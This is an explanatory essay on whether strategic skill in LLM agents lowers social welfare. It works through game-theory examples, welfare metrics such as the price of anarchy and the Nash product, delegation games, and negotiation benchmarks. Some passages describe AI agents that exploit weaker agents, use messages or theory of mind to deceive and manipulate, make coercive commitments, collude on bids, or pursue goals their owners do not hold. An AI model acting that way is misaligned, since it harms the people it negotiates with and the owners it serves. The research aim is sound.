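# Whether strategic skill in AI agents lowers social welfare, and how to measure the gap

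## What strategic skill and social welfare mean

People and companies have begun to use AI agents to negotiate, make purchases and use shared resources. These agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that act on someone's behalf. When agents with different owners interact, each owner's outcome depends on what all the agents do. *Strategic skill* is an agent's ability to choose actions that serve its own objective, given how others will act. *Social welfare* is the sum of what everyone counted gets from the interaction, unless another way of combining their outcomes is specified. An owner has an obvious reason to want a more skilful agent, but the group may not, because that agent may increase the total gain, take a larger share of it, or reduce it while trying to take more.

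### Games and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. A *game* consists of players, the actions each can take, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the result. A player's *best response* is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. One action *dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do.

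In a *Nash equilibrium* every player's choice is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the concept assumes each player correctly predicts how the others will behave. It therefore describes the outcome that skilful players settle into, which may still be bad for them.

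A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which no such change is possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" to mean any outcome off that frontier among agents whose goals partly differ. A lawsuit and an overfished lake both count as conflict in this sense, because everyone involved could have done better.

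In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always another's loss, so skill affects who wins but not the players' combined payoff. In a *positive-sum* game, the players can increase their combined payoff. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two actions each can face, distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. In the great majority, the players have at least some interest in common. The catalogue doesn't measure how often each game comes up in life, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too. Machine players became famous for their great strategic skill at chess, go and two-player poker, which are zero-sum games where skill cannot raise or lower social welfare.

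### Adding up payoffs

Summing payoffs treats one player's unit as equal to another's, an assumption that game theory doesn't justify. Suppose outcome X gives Ann 4 and Ben 3, while outcome Y gives Ann 2 and Ben 6. The sum favours Y, by 8 to 7. If we multiply all of Ann's payoffs by ten, she still ranks the outcomes the same way and would act the same, but the sum now favours X, by 43 to 26. A sum is meaningful only after someone has chosen a common unit. Money can be that unit when the payoffs are money, although a hundred pounds matters more to some people than to others.

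The sum also ignores distribution. It ranks a split of 9 and 2 above a split of 5 and 5. Economists sometimes reply that the winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead, which is the idea behind Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, but the loser may never actually be compensated. One alternative is to multiply the players' gains instead of adding them. The product is higher for 5 and 5 (25) than for 9 and 2 (18), and rescaling one player's gains does not change its rankings. However, it requires an agreed starting point for measuring each gain, and it does not show the players' total payoff as the sum does.

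Social welfare also depends on whose payoffs are included. Two sellers who fix prices raise their joint payoff and lower their customers' payoffs, so whether their cooperation raises welfare depends on whether the customers are counted. The welfare at stake is ultimately that of the agents' owners. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, which they distinguish from wellbeing. An agent that has misunderstood what its owner wants can do well by that measure and leave the owner worse off.

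### Skill, capability and disposition

Strategic skill is narrower than general capability. A model may write excellent code and still accept the first offer it receives, or fail to detect that its opponent is copying its moves. Skill also differs from *disposition*, which is what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. An agent may cooperate because it didn't recognize that it could gain by defecting, or because it recognized this and chose not to, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

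Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, give an idea of how much disposition can matter when the underlying model stays fixed. They had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies for a long series of prisoner's dilemmas (the game set out below), with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies scored 3.00 points a round against one another, the most that mutual cooperation can yield in that version of the game. Its aggressive strategies scored 1.81. But the aggressive strategies also did poorly against standard strategies written by people, so the instruction may have changed how well the models wrote strategies as well as the attitude they adopted.

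### One ability in two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which a player can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 2. Each cell below shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

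| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3 in this example. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

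Let both players have the same ability in both games: each predicts what the other will do and plays a best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects cooperation gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A player who expects defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection dominates, both players defect, and they share a total of 2 where 4 was available. More accurate prediction would not help them, because no prediction changes the choice. (Playing the game repeatedly with the same partner can change it, since a defection today may then cost cooperation tomorrow.)

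In the stag hunt, each player does best by matching what they expect the other to do. Hunting stag yields on average 4 times the probability that the other player also hunts stag, so it beats the certain 3 from hunting hare once that probability exceeds three quarters. Two players who predict each other correctly will not end up with only one hunting stag, which gives a total of 3. They may both hunt stag, for a total of 8, the highest possible. They may also both hunt hare, for a total of 6, and keep doing so because neither would gain by switching alone.

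Talking might get them from 6 to 8, although prediction alone does not. Dafoe and colleagues point out that announcing "stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who believes the announcement will want to hunt stag, which gives the speaker a reason to do the same. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is not self-committing, because the speaker does best to defect whether or not the other player believes him.

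### One agent, all agents, and the gap between them

The question "Does skill raise welfare?" can refer to three different changes. One agent may improve while the others stay the same, all the agents may improve equally, or the gap between strong and weak agents may widen while average skill stays the same. The two games show that one of these changes can raise welfare while another lowers it.

The unskilled player here chooses between the two actions by flipping a coin. The skilled player knows this, but not how the coin will land, and plays a best response. In the stag hunt, the best response to a coin-flipper is hare, because stag would give an average payoff of only 2. The table shows average payoffs, with the skilled player listed first in the mixed pair.

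| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Two coin-flippers | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |
| One skilled, one coin-flipper | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Two skilled players | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6, or 4 + 4 = 8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff falls whenever either player improves. In the stag hunt, it can fall or rise. When one player improves, the total falls from 5 to 4.5, because the skilled hunter stops hunting stag with an unreliable partner and gains 0.5, while the partner loses 1. When both improve, the total rises to 6 or 8. The drop when one player improves depends on how the other plays. If the unskilled partner had hunted stag nine times in ten instead of five, the skilled hunter would have hunted stag too, and the total would have risen from 5.4 to 7.5.

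We can isolate the effect of a skill gap by pairing the same four players, two skilled and two who choose by coin flip, in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four earn a total of 5 whether they are paired with their own type or with the other. In mixed pairs, each skilled player earns 2 and each coin-flipper 0.5, compared with 1 and 1.5 when each type plays its own. In the stag hunt, mixed pairs earn a total of 9, compared with 11 or 13 when each type plays its own. A wider skill gap may therefore only redistribute payoffs, or it may also reduce the total.

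It can also protect the total. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each may swerve or go straight. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, both get 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. When only one driver can commit to going straight, the other's best response is to swerve, and the total is 2, the highest possible. If both gain the ability to commit and use it before learning what the other has done, they crash. Helping the weaker driver catch up therefore makes the crash possible.

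This limits what any single experiment can establish. Researchers cannot infer how a market full of strong models would fare from a trial in which a strong model plays a weak one, or what happens to someone who uses a weak model from a trial between two copies of a strong one.

### Two opposed claims

On one view, more skilled agents find more mutual gains. They spot trades that clumsy agents miss, work out what the other side wants, and avoid mismatches like the lone stag hunter's. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures among agents with the same goal to ease as general capabilities improve, and they note that AI systems could help settle disputes by searching through more possible solutions or by monitoring agreements. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that large gains in cooperative competence, if widely spread, tend to raise welfare on balance. They argue that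 cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so any harm has to come indirectly, for instance to people left out. Gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel when everybody has them, as when two chess players train equally hard, while gains in the power to cooperate add up. They also point to history, in which tribes gave way to cities and cities to states. The cancelling argument is a good one for skills that only transfer wealth, but for skills that destroy wealth it depends on deterrence, which can fail. The history shows that large cooperative structures outlasted small ones, but not that the people inside or outside them were better off.

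The opposing view is that more skilled agents find more ways to exploit others and to defect. Inconvenience keeps some selfish behavior in check. Hammond and colleagues give the example of booking a table at every restaurant in town and later cancelling all but one, which few people would do but an AI assistant could do in minutes. They warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when the problem is what the agents want rather than how competent they are. They also expect that stronger agents might out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, so that people with weak agents, or none, fall further behind. Tests of recent models give this view some support. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length first. But the same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules so that cooperation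 could benefit them, for example by letting players sign contracts that attach payments to actions. This suggests that the models respond to the payoffs they face rather than having a fixed preference for defection.

### Skills that serve both ends

Many strategic skills are *dual-use*, as researchers on cooperative AI have stressed since Dafoe and colleagues' paper, so the dispute is hard to settle by sorting skills into helpful and harmful ones and training only the helpful kind. Understanding what a partner needs makes it easier to find a deal that suits both, but it also exposes the partner's weak points. An agent that has learned to send messages others believe can use them to share information or to deceive. *7 Back-fire Risks*, course material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies the same label to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, which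 can serve manipulation as well as cooperation.

Commitment is perhaps the clearest case. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that credibly binds itself to erase any private information it receives, which no human negotiator can do. A party with secrets could then speak frankly. But the same ability can also make threats credible. They note that ransomware works better for a criminal who can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment.

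The overlap may not be complete. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some capabilities favour cooperation over coercion, and suggest two candidates. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because a listener who is worse off for listening can stop. The other is commitment that needs the consent of several parties, such as a legal contract, rather than commitment that a single party can impose. They pose both as research questions. The safeguard in cheap talk only works if the listener notices in time that the conversation is harming it, and a much weaker agent may not.

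## Measuring how much welfare is lost

If the same skill can serve both cooperation and coercion, we have to judge its effect in a given case by the results. But the total payoff is hard to interpret on its own. Two negotiators with a combined payoff of 80 may have done well or badly, depending on how much they could have reached together and what they would have had without a deal.

### Normalised welfare

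*Normalised welfare* places the total on a scale between those two points:

(W − W₀) / (W* − W₀)

W is the welfare the agents achieved, W* is the best feasible welfare, and W₀ is a baseline, usually what everyone would have without an agreement. The score is 1 at the best feasible outcome, 0 at the baseline, and negative below the baseline. *Welfare regret* is W* − W, the shortfall in the original units. Researchers can also score offers on the same scale to calculate the *realisation gap*, the difference between the best offer the agents proposed and the outcome they reached.

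Suppose a factory and a supplier would have a combined 50 without a contract and 100 with the best contract, and they sign one that gives them 80. They gain 30 of a possible 50, so they score 0.6, and their welfare regret is 20. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a simpler efficiency ratio, the achieved total divided by the best total, with no baseline subtracted. On that measure the same contract scores 0.8, but two agents who signed nothing would still score 0.5. A researcher could also use the total that two simple scripted negotiators would reach as the baseline. If that total is 70, the contract at 80 scores only 0.33. Each baseline is reasonable, but scores that use different baselines are not comparable.

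Whose welfare is counted can matter even more. Suppose the contract worth 100 to the two firms involves night deliveries that lower the neighbours' welfare by 40, while the contract they signed lowers it by 5. With the neighbours included, total welfare is 60 under the night-delivery contract, 75 under the signed contract and 50 with no contract. If these are the only options, the signed contract is now the best feasible outcome and scores 1, while the contract that was best for the two firms together scores 0.4.

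The scale is also unstable when there is little to gain. If the best contract were worth 51 instead of 100, a contract worth 49 would score −1, even though the firms would have lost only 1 unit. Welfare regret is more informative in such cases.

### The price of anarchy

Normalised welfare evaluates one outcome, whereas the *price of anarchy* measures how much welfare self-interested play can lose across a whole game or class of games. It is the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to welfare in equilibrium. When the outcome is something to minimise, such as travel time, the ratio is its value in the worst equilibrium divided by its lowest possible value.

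The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A thousand drivers travel from one town to another, and each can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is therefore faster unless everyone uses it, in which case both roads take an hour. In equilibrium, all the drivers take the narrow road and spend an hour travelling.

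To find the best outcome, put a fraction x of the drivers on the narrow road and the rest on the wide one. The average journey in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

which is smallest when x is one half. The average is then three quarters of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Nobody would lose from the even split, since the drivers on the wide road still take an hour and the others take half an hour. But it does not last, because any driver on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching.

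Drivers who chose a road by flipping a coin would split about evenly, and so come very close to the best outcome by accident. If one of them learns the travel times, he takes the narrow road every day and always arrives in about 30 minutes, while the delay he adds for the others is tiny. If all of them learn the travel times, they all take an hour, and the driver who learned first has lost his advantage too. (Experiments on crowding have since put language models in similar positions.)

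Sakos's *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (2025) explains that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any road network in which each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, provided that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If individual drivers are large enough to affect the delays, the worst ratio is 5/2. The worst ratio grows without limit as delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours instead of x, the ratio would be about 3.5.

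### Agents that are not at equilibrium

A bound on the price of anarchy applies to every equilibrium, including the worst. The price of anarchy is 4/2 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma and 8/6 in the stag hunt, even though the stag hunt's better equilibrium loses no welfare.

By itself, the bound applies only to agents that are playing an equilibrium. The pairs of coin-flippers did better than equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the stag hunt.

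Some bounds do extend to players who are still learning. *Learning in Games* (2016) describes a large class, *smooth games*, that includes many routing games and auctions. In these games the same bound holds in the long run, even without an equilibrium, if players have *no regret*, meaning that each does at least as well on average as it would have done by repeating any single action throughout. (Unlike welfare regret, this regret compares one player's own payoffs.) The bound is a factor of 1.33 for routing games like Pigou's and 1.58 for first-price auctions. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) stresses that the extension depends on average regret becoming small, and it examines learning that does not settle, where the price of anarchy may be too optimistic. A language model that misreads the rules or bids out of habit may never reach small average regret, so researchers would have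 to measure its regret before applying the bound.

### First-price auctions between AI agents

A factor of 1.58 means that welfare is at least 63% of the best possible, so the loss in a real market could be large. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that loss is likely when AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects the reward.

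An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so a strategic agent bids less than its value, which is called *shading*. If every agent shades by the same proportion, the agent with the highest value still wins, and shading only moves money from the platform to the winner. Welfare falls when agents shade by different amounts and one with a lower value wins. For example, if an agent with a value of 10 bids 6 and an agent with a value of 8 bids 7, the second wins and the market achieves 80% of the available welfare.

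Trivedi and colleagues express the price of anarchy as the fraction of the best possible welfare that remains at equilibrium, so a higher number is better. Earlier work had proved that this fraction is at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, however the agents' values are distributed. If the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. Agents' values for the same prompt are rarely independent, because a hard prompt is hard for everyone. But Trivedi and colleagues prove that the higher guarantee still holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once the agents know what kind of prompt it is.

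Their main result concerns a *competitive floor*. Suppose at least two agents always have values of at least a fraction α of the average best value. Competition between them forces the winning bid up to that floor, and the winner's value must be at least as high as its bid. The general guarantee of 63% still applies to whatever lies above the floor, so the market keeps at least

α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/e)

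of the best welfare. With α at one half, this is 82%. A less reliable floor offers less protection, unless many agents reach it. If agents reach 90% of the average best value nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at 63% with two such agents, but it is 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

To test the bounds, Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions using a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers from 112 language models. They used 110 of the models as bidders and set each one's value to its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost that grew with the model's size. Bids could depend on the bidder's own value and the general type of prompt. A solver searched for approximate equilibria, including one steered towards low welfare. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare at the typical equilibrium and 98.8% at the low-welfare one. The competitive floor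 guaranteed only 79.9% for this market. Sending each type of prompt to the model that did best on average for that type achieved 89.4%, because this method could not use the bidders' private information about which prompts suited them.

Realised welfare can exceed the bound by this much because the bound allows for the most damaging pattern of values consistent with the floor, which real values need not follow. The calculation also ignores near-independence, which separately helps the auction work well. In smaller markets, the loss depended on the mix of models. When one strong general-purpose model faced three weak or specialised ones, the winner shaded its bid by 29.1% on average, and the market lost 5.1% of its welfare at the bad equilibrium. A market with two general-purpose models and two weak ones lost 0.8%.

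These results are encouraging about skilled bidders in competitive markets, but the solver chose the bids in the experiment, searching for ones at or near the best response. The results therefore don't show how much welfare would survive if language models did the bidding. The study also counts welfare as the agents' profits plus the platform's revenue, and it assumes that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them. Bidders who agreed to keep their bids low while letting the best one win would take money from the platform without changing measured welfare.

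### Delegation games

In the auction, an agent's payoff represents what its owner wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) drop that assumption in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their model, each owner, called a *principal*, has one agent, and only the agents act. A *delegation game* therefore has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one that the agents pursue and one that the principals receive. The model is meant to explain the principals' welfare regret.

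In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars are built to value speed and comfort, and both do worse if they take the same road. Their passengers, Ann and Ben, have their own preferences. Each pair of payoffs lists the payoff for Ann or her car first.

| Ann's car, Ben's car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
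|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The autobahn is the dominant choice for both cars, so two skilled cars both take it. The passengers get 5 when they could have had 10. If Ann's car had acted on Ann's preferences, it would have taken the beachfront road, and the passengers' regret would have been zero.

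Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1. *Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. To calculate it, they put both sets of payoffs into a standard form, so that differences of scale do not count, and measure the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite ones score 0. The full version of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives an alignment of 5/6 for Ben's car and 1/3 for Ann's.

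*Individual capability* measures an agent's strategic skill as a number. Given what the others do, an agent has a worst and a best available payoff, and its capability is how far along the range from worst to best its payoff falls. If Ben's car takes the autobahn, Ann's car gets 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront road. If Ann's car chooses by coin flip, it averages 2.5, so its capability is 0.5.

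*Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are. Formally, it compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total. *Collective capability* measures how far the agents move from their worst equilibrium towards the best outcome, whether through communication, commitments, norms or institutions. When both cars are perfectly skilled, a total of 6 means a collective capability of 0, 7 means 0.5, and 8 means 1.

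The central theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' regret. Write P for the principals' average payoff, A for the agents', and an asterisk for the highest possible value of either:

P* − P ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(A₀ − Aₑ) + (1 − CC)(A* − A₀)] + R

The sum covers misalignment between agents and their principals. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the size of its principal's stakes, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The square brackets contain the losses from the agents' own play. A₀ is the agents' welfare in the worst exact equilibrium, and Aₑ is the lowest welfare they could settle into given their actual individual capabilities, so the difference is the welfare they could lose through individual mistakes. The rest of the bracket is what they lose by failing to cooperate, where CC is collective capability. The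 factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

The remainder R concerns *calibration*, or how much weight each principal gets. Agents can be perfectly aligned and cooperative and still choose the wrong compromise for their principals. If one agent's payoffs are much too large for its principal's stakes, the agents will maximise their own total by favouring that principal. The result will be on the principals' Pareto frontier, but it may not give them the highest total. R disappears if all the agents' payoffs are in the same proportion to their principals' payoffs, or if all the agents prefer the same outcome.

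Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, found the outcomes consistent with all four measures, and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes. Welfare rose with each measure. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to small games being easier to coordinate in. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theorem's upper bound was further from the actual regret. But no agents learned or made decisions in these experiments. The outcomes had to fit a chosen level of collective capability, so the experiments could not show whether more skilled individuals would keep cooperating.

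Some of these measures are easier than others for an outside observer to estimate by watching agents play. Alignment is fairly easy, because the observer can compare payoffs across the outcomes that occur. Capability is much harder, because it depends on how the outcome compares with better and worse alternatives, which agents of fixed ability may never produce. An observer who sees agents only when they act together also can't tell how well each would do alone. If payoffs are never negative and the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together, enough data will give upper limits on both kinds of capability. In a test on 100 random games, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate than those of capability. Welfare regret is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, where nobody may know the best feasible outcome. Comparing the result with the best outcome seen so far may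 underestimate the regret but cannot overestimate it.

### Can individual skill alone increase regret?

In the two-car example, if Ben's car is skilled and Ann's chooses by coin flip, Ann's car takes the beachfront road half the time and the passengers' total averages 7.5. If Ann's car becomes fully skilled, it always takes the autobahn and the total drops to 5. Its individual capability rises from 0.5 to 1, while the passengers' regret doubles from 2.5 to 5. Ann is worse off because her car has become better at pursuing something she does not want.

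Strategic skill can lower welfare even when each player wants exactly what its principal wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, replacing two coin-flippers with two such skilled players raises welfare regret from 1 to 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and perfectly skilled agents can lose nearly all the available welfare, as happens in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection leaves the players with almost nothing.

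In the theorem, greater individual capability can only lower the ceiling on regret or leave it unchanged, provided that collective capability stays fixed. In both examples, however, the gain in individual skill reduces collective capability from 0.5 to 0, because the unskilled agents had been cooperating by mistake. If "skill alone" means that training changes nothing else about an agent, more skill can increase regret. If it means that the group also stays equally good at cooperating, more skill raises the welfare that the agents are guaranteed, and any extra harm to the principals must come through misalignment or poor calibration. For instance, when agents want exactly the opposite of what their principals want, whatever helps the agents hurts the principals.

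Low skill can lower welfare too. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a game whose only exact equilibrium gives everyone their best possible payoff, but agents that play slightly worse than best responses can get stuck with almost nothing. Small individual mistakes can reinforce one another in a group, so losing skill can reduce welfare as much as gaining it.

### What an efficiency score hides

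Normalised welfare, welfare regret and the price of anarchy all use total welfare, so they don't measure how it is divided. Pie share, the fraction of the joint surplus that one party gets, measures the division directly. Another option is a single score that falls when a deal is wasteful or lopsided.

The usual choice is the product of gains mentioned earlier. It is called the *Nash product* when each party's gain is measured from what that party would have without a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome with the highest Nash product. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) divides the achieved product by that maximum, so the bargaining solution scores 1. For two parties who can divide 10 however they like, the scores compare as follows.

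| Gains | Normalised welfare | Nash product | Normalised Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.36 |

The normalised product is higher for an even deal that wastes a fifth of the surplus than for a lopsided deal that wastes nothing. It is the same for the 9 and 1 split as for an even deal that wastes two fifths, so it cannot replace the efficiency score. Within a single negotiation, the normalised product does not depend on the units of either party's payoffs, whereas the raw product does.

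The score is misleading when a deal leaves both parties worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* therefore also reports how often both parties do at least as well as they would without a deal. A high product also does not mean that the parties end up with equal amounts. Suppose they are dividing 10, and without a deal one would get 6 and the other nothing. The bargaining solution splits the remaining 4 evenly, so they end up with 8 and 2.

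*From Chats to Markets* (2026) shows how much a comparison between models can depend on whether deals are judged by efficiency alone or also by how evenly they split the surplus. It introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks for language models acting as buyers and sellers. A Claude model came within 5% of the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of the tasks, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. When the deals also had to have a Nash product of at least 0.20, the rates fell to 8.5% and 8.1%, so almost all of Claude's lead came from uneven deals. An even split of the full surplus has a Nash product of 0.25 on this scale, and on the frontier itself the 0.20 threshold rules out any split more uneven than about 72 to 28.

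A study can report several measures instead of choosing one. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports the rate of agreement, each side's payoff, the sum of the payoffs, the distance from the Pareto frontier and the distance from the Nash bargaining solution. Readers can then tell whether negotiators failed to agree, agreed on something wasteful, or divided a good deal unevenly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) argues that even outcome data like this is not enough to decide whether to use an agent. It recommends also recording the agent's strategy and checking it against its owner's intentions and tolerance for risk, a check that Ann's car would fail even if its own payoffs were high.

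## Separating value created from value captured

Negotiation researchers distinguished how much value a deal creates from how the parties divide it decades before AI agents began to bargain. MIT Sloan credits Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 book on talks between unions and employers, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, with introducing the terms distributive and integrative bargaining. *Distributive bargaining* is zero-sum, as when a union and an employer argue over a wage. In *integrative bargaining*, the two sides look for terms that make both better off, such as a shift pattern that suits the workers and keeps the machines running. Most negotiations mix the two, and Walton and McKersie didn't think a negotiator could simply pick one.

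David Lax and James Sebenius called the two activities *creating* and *claiming* value in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). They argued that the two interfere with each other, a problem they named the Negotiator's Dilemma. According to a reading guide from the University at Buffalo, they argued that claiming tactics can undermine the creation of value, and that a party trying to create value can be exploited by one trying to claim it.

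Suppose early delivery is worth 30 to a buyer and costs the seller 5, so including it in the contract creates 25 in value. A seller who admits the low cost may get only 6 for it, while one who claims a cost of 25 may get 27. But if the buyer also bluffs and says early delivery is worth only 15, they will probably leave it out and lose the 25. The incentives resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma, although negotiators can talk freely and may expect to deal with each other again.

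*Value creation* is the change in joint surplus, whoever receives it. *Value capture* is a gain that one party takes from another's surplus. Claiming is broader than capture. A negotiator who finds a trade worth 20 and keeps all of it has claimed 20 but captured nothing, because the other side is no worse off.

### Measuring the pie and its division

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures value created and value captured by testing 13 language models from 2025 on negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses. Each party has a *walk-away value*, the payoff from its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). A party's *surplus* is its payoff from the deal minus its walk-away value. The *total pie* is the sum of the surpluses, and each party's *pie share* is its fraction of that total.

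For example, suppose a candidate's current job is worth 70 to her, and an employer's second-choice candidate is worth 50 to the employer. They agree on a contract worth 85 to her and 75 to the employer. Their surpluses are 15 and 25, so the total surplus is 40 and her share is 37.5%. If the best possible contract would have produced a total surplus of 50, the deal's efficiency is 40/50, or 0.8, which is normalised welfare with the walk-away values as the baseline.

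Pie share depends heavily on that baseline. If the candidate had held another offer worth 80, the same contract would still have given her a payoff of 85, but a surplus of only 5 and a share of 17%. The share is undefined if the total pie is zero.

The AgenticPay benchmark in *From Chats to Markets* shows how negotiation can create surplus when price is one of several terms. The buyer's payoff is its base value minus the price, and the seller's is the price minus its cost. Each payoff also includes the value that side places on the other terms. The price cancels when we add the two payoffs, so changing it only moves surplus from one side to the other. Other terms can increase the total if the parties value them differently. Suppose each extra month of a lease is worth 20 to the landlord and costs the tenant 5 in lost flexibility. Extending the lease from 6 months to 12 creates 90 in surplus,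 and the rent determines how they split it. If each extra month cost the tenant 25 instead, the shortest lease would give the highest total surplus.

AgenticPay divides each side's surplus by the largest possible joint surplus. The two results, r_b for the buyer and r_s for the seller, add up to normalised welfare. But the benchmark's main measure, GlobalScore, combines several things. For a valid deal reached in round t, it is

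GlobalScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 320 · r_b · r_s)

An even split of the full surplus in the first round scores 100. Because the formula uses the Nash product, it too can give a lopsided deal and a wasteful one the same score. BuyerScore and SellerScore replace the product term with 80 times that side's r. All three scores include 20 points for reaching a deal, so a buyer who gains nothing from a valid first-round deal still has a BuyerScore of 20.

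### When size and share rankings disagree

Zhu and colleagues measured pie size by having each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself, and share by having different models negotiate with each other. The table compares the results for seven of the 13 models. The share ranking comes from two scenarios, a job offer and a licence for an invention, each with several issues to settle.

| Model | Average pie, as % of the maximum | Rank by pie size | Rank by pie share |
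|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.2 | 5 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 13 | 5 |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pairs of business students averaged 87.4% of the maximum pie on the same exercise. Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students but had the highest rating for share.

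The two rankings use different scenarios, which weakens the comparison. The confidence intervals for share also overlap among the leading models, so Claude's first place is not secure. But Claude also came first on the job offer in the share ranking, which closely resembles the one used to measure pie size, so the scenarios alone are unlikely to explain the contrast. Claude was not simply a hard bargainer either, because it came 11th when the models haggled over a single price with a fixed pie, while GPT-5 came first.

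Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a harness that, before each message, had them summarise the offers so far and what the other side seemed to want, and then plan their next move. With the harness, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 90.3% of the maximum pie, up from 80.0%. But when all the models used it against each other on several issues, Claude's average share fell from 58.9% to 50.8%, and it dropped from first place to fourth. The harness had helped other models compete for the pie, and a ranking by share doesn't measure Claude's improvement at enlarging it.

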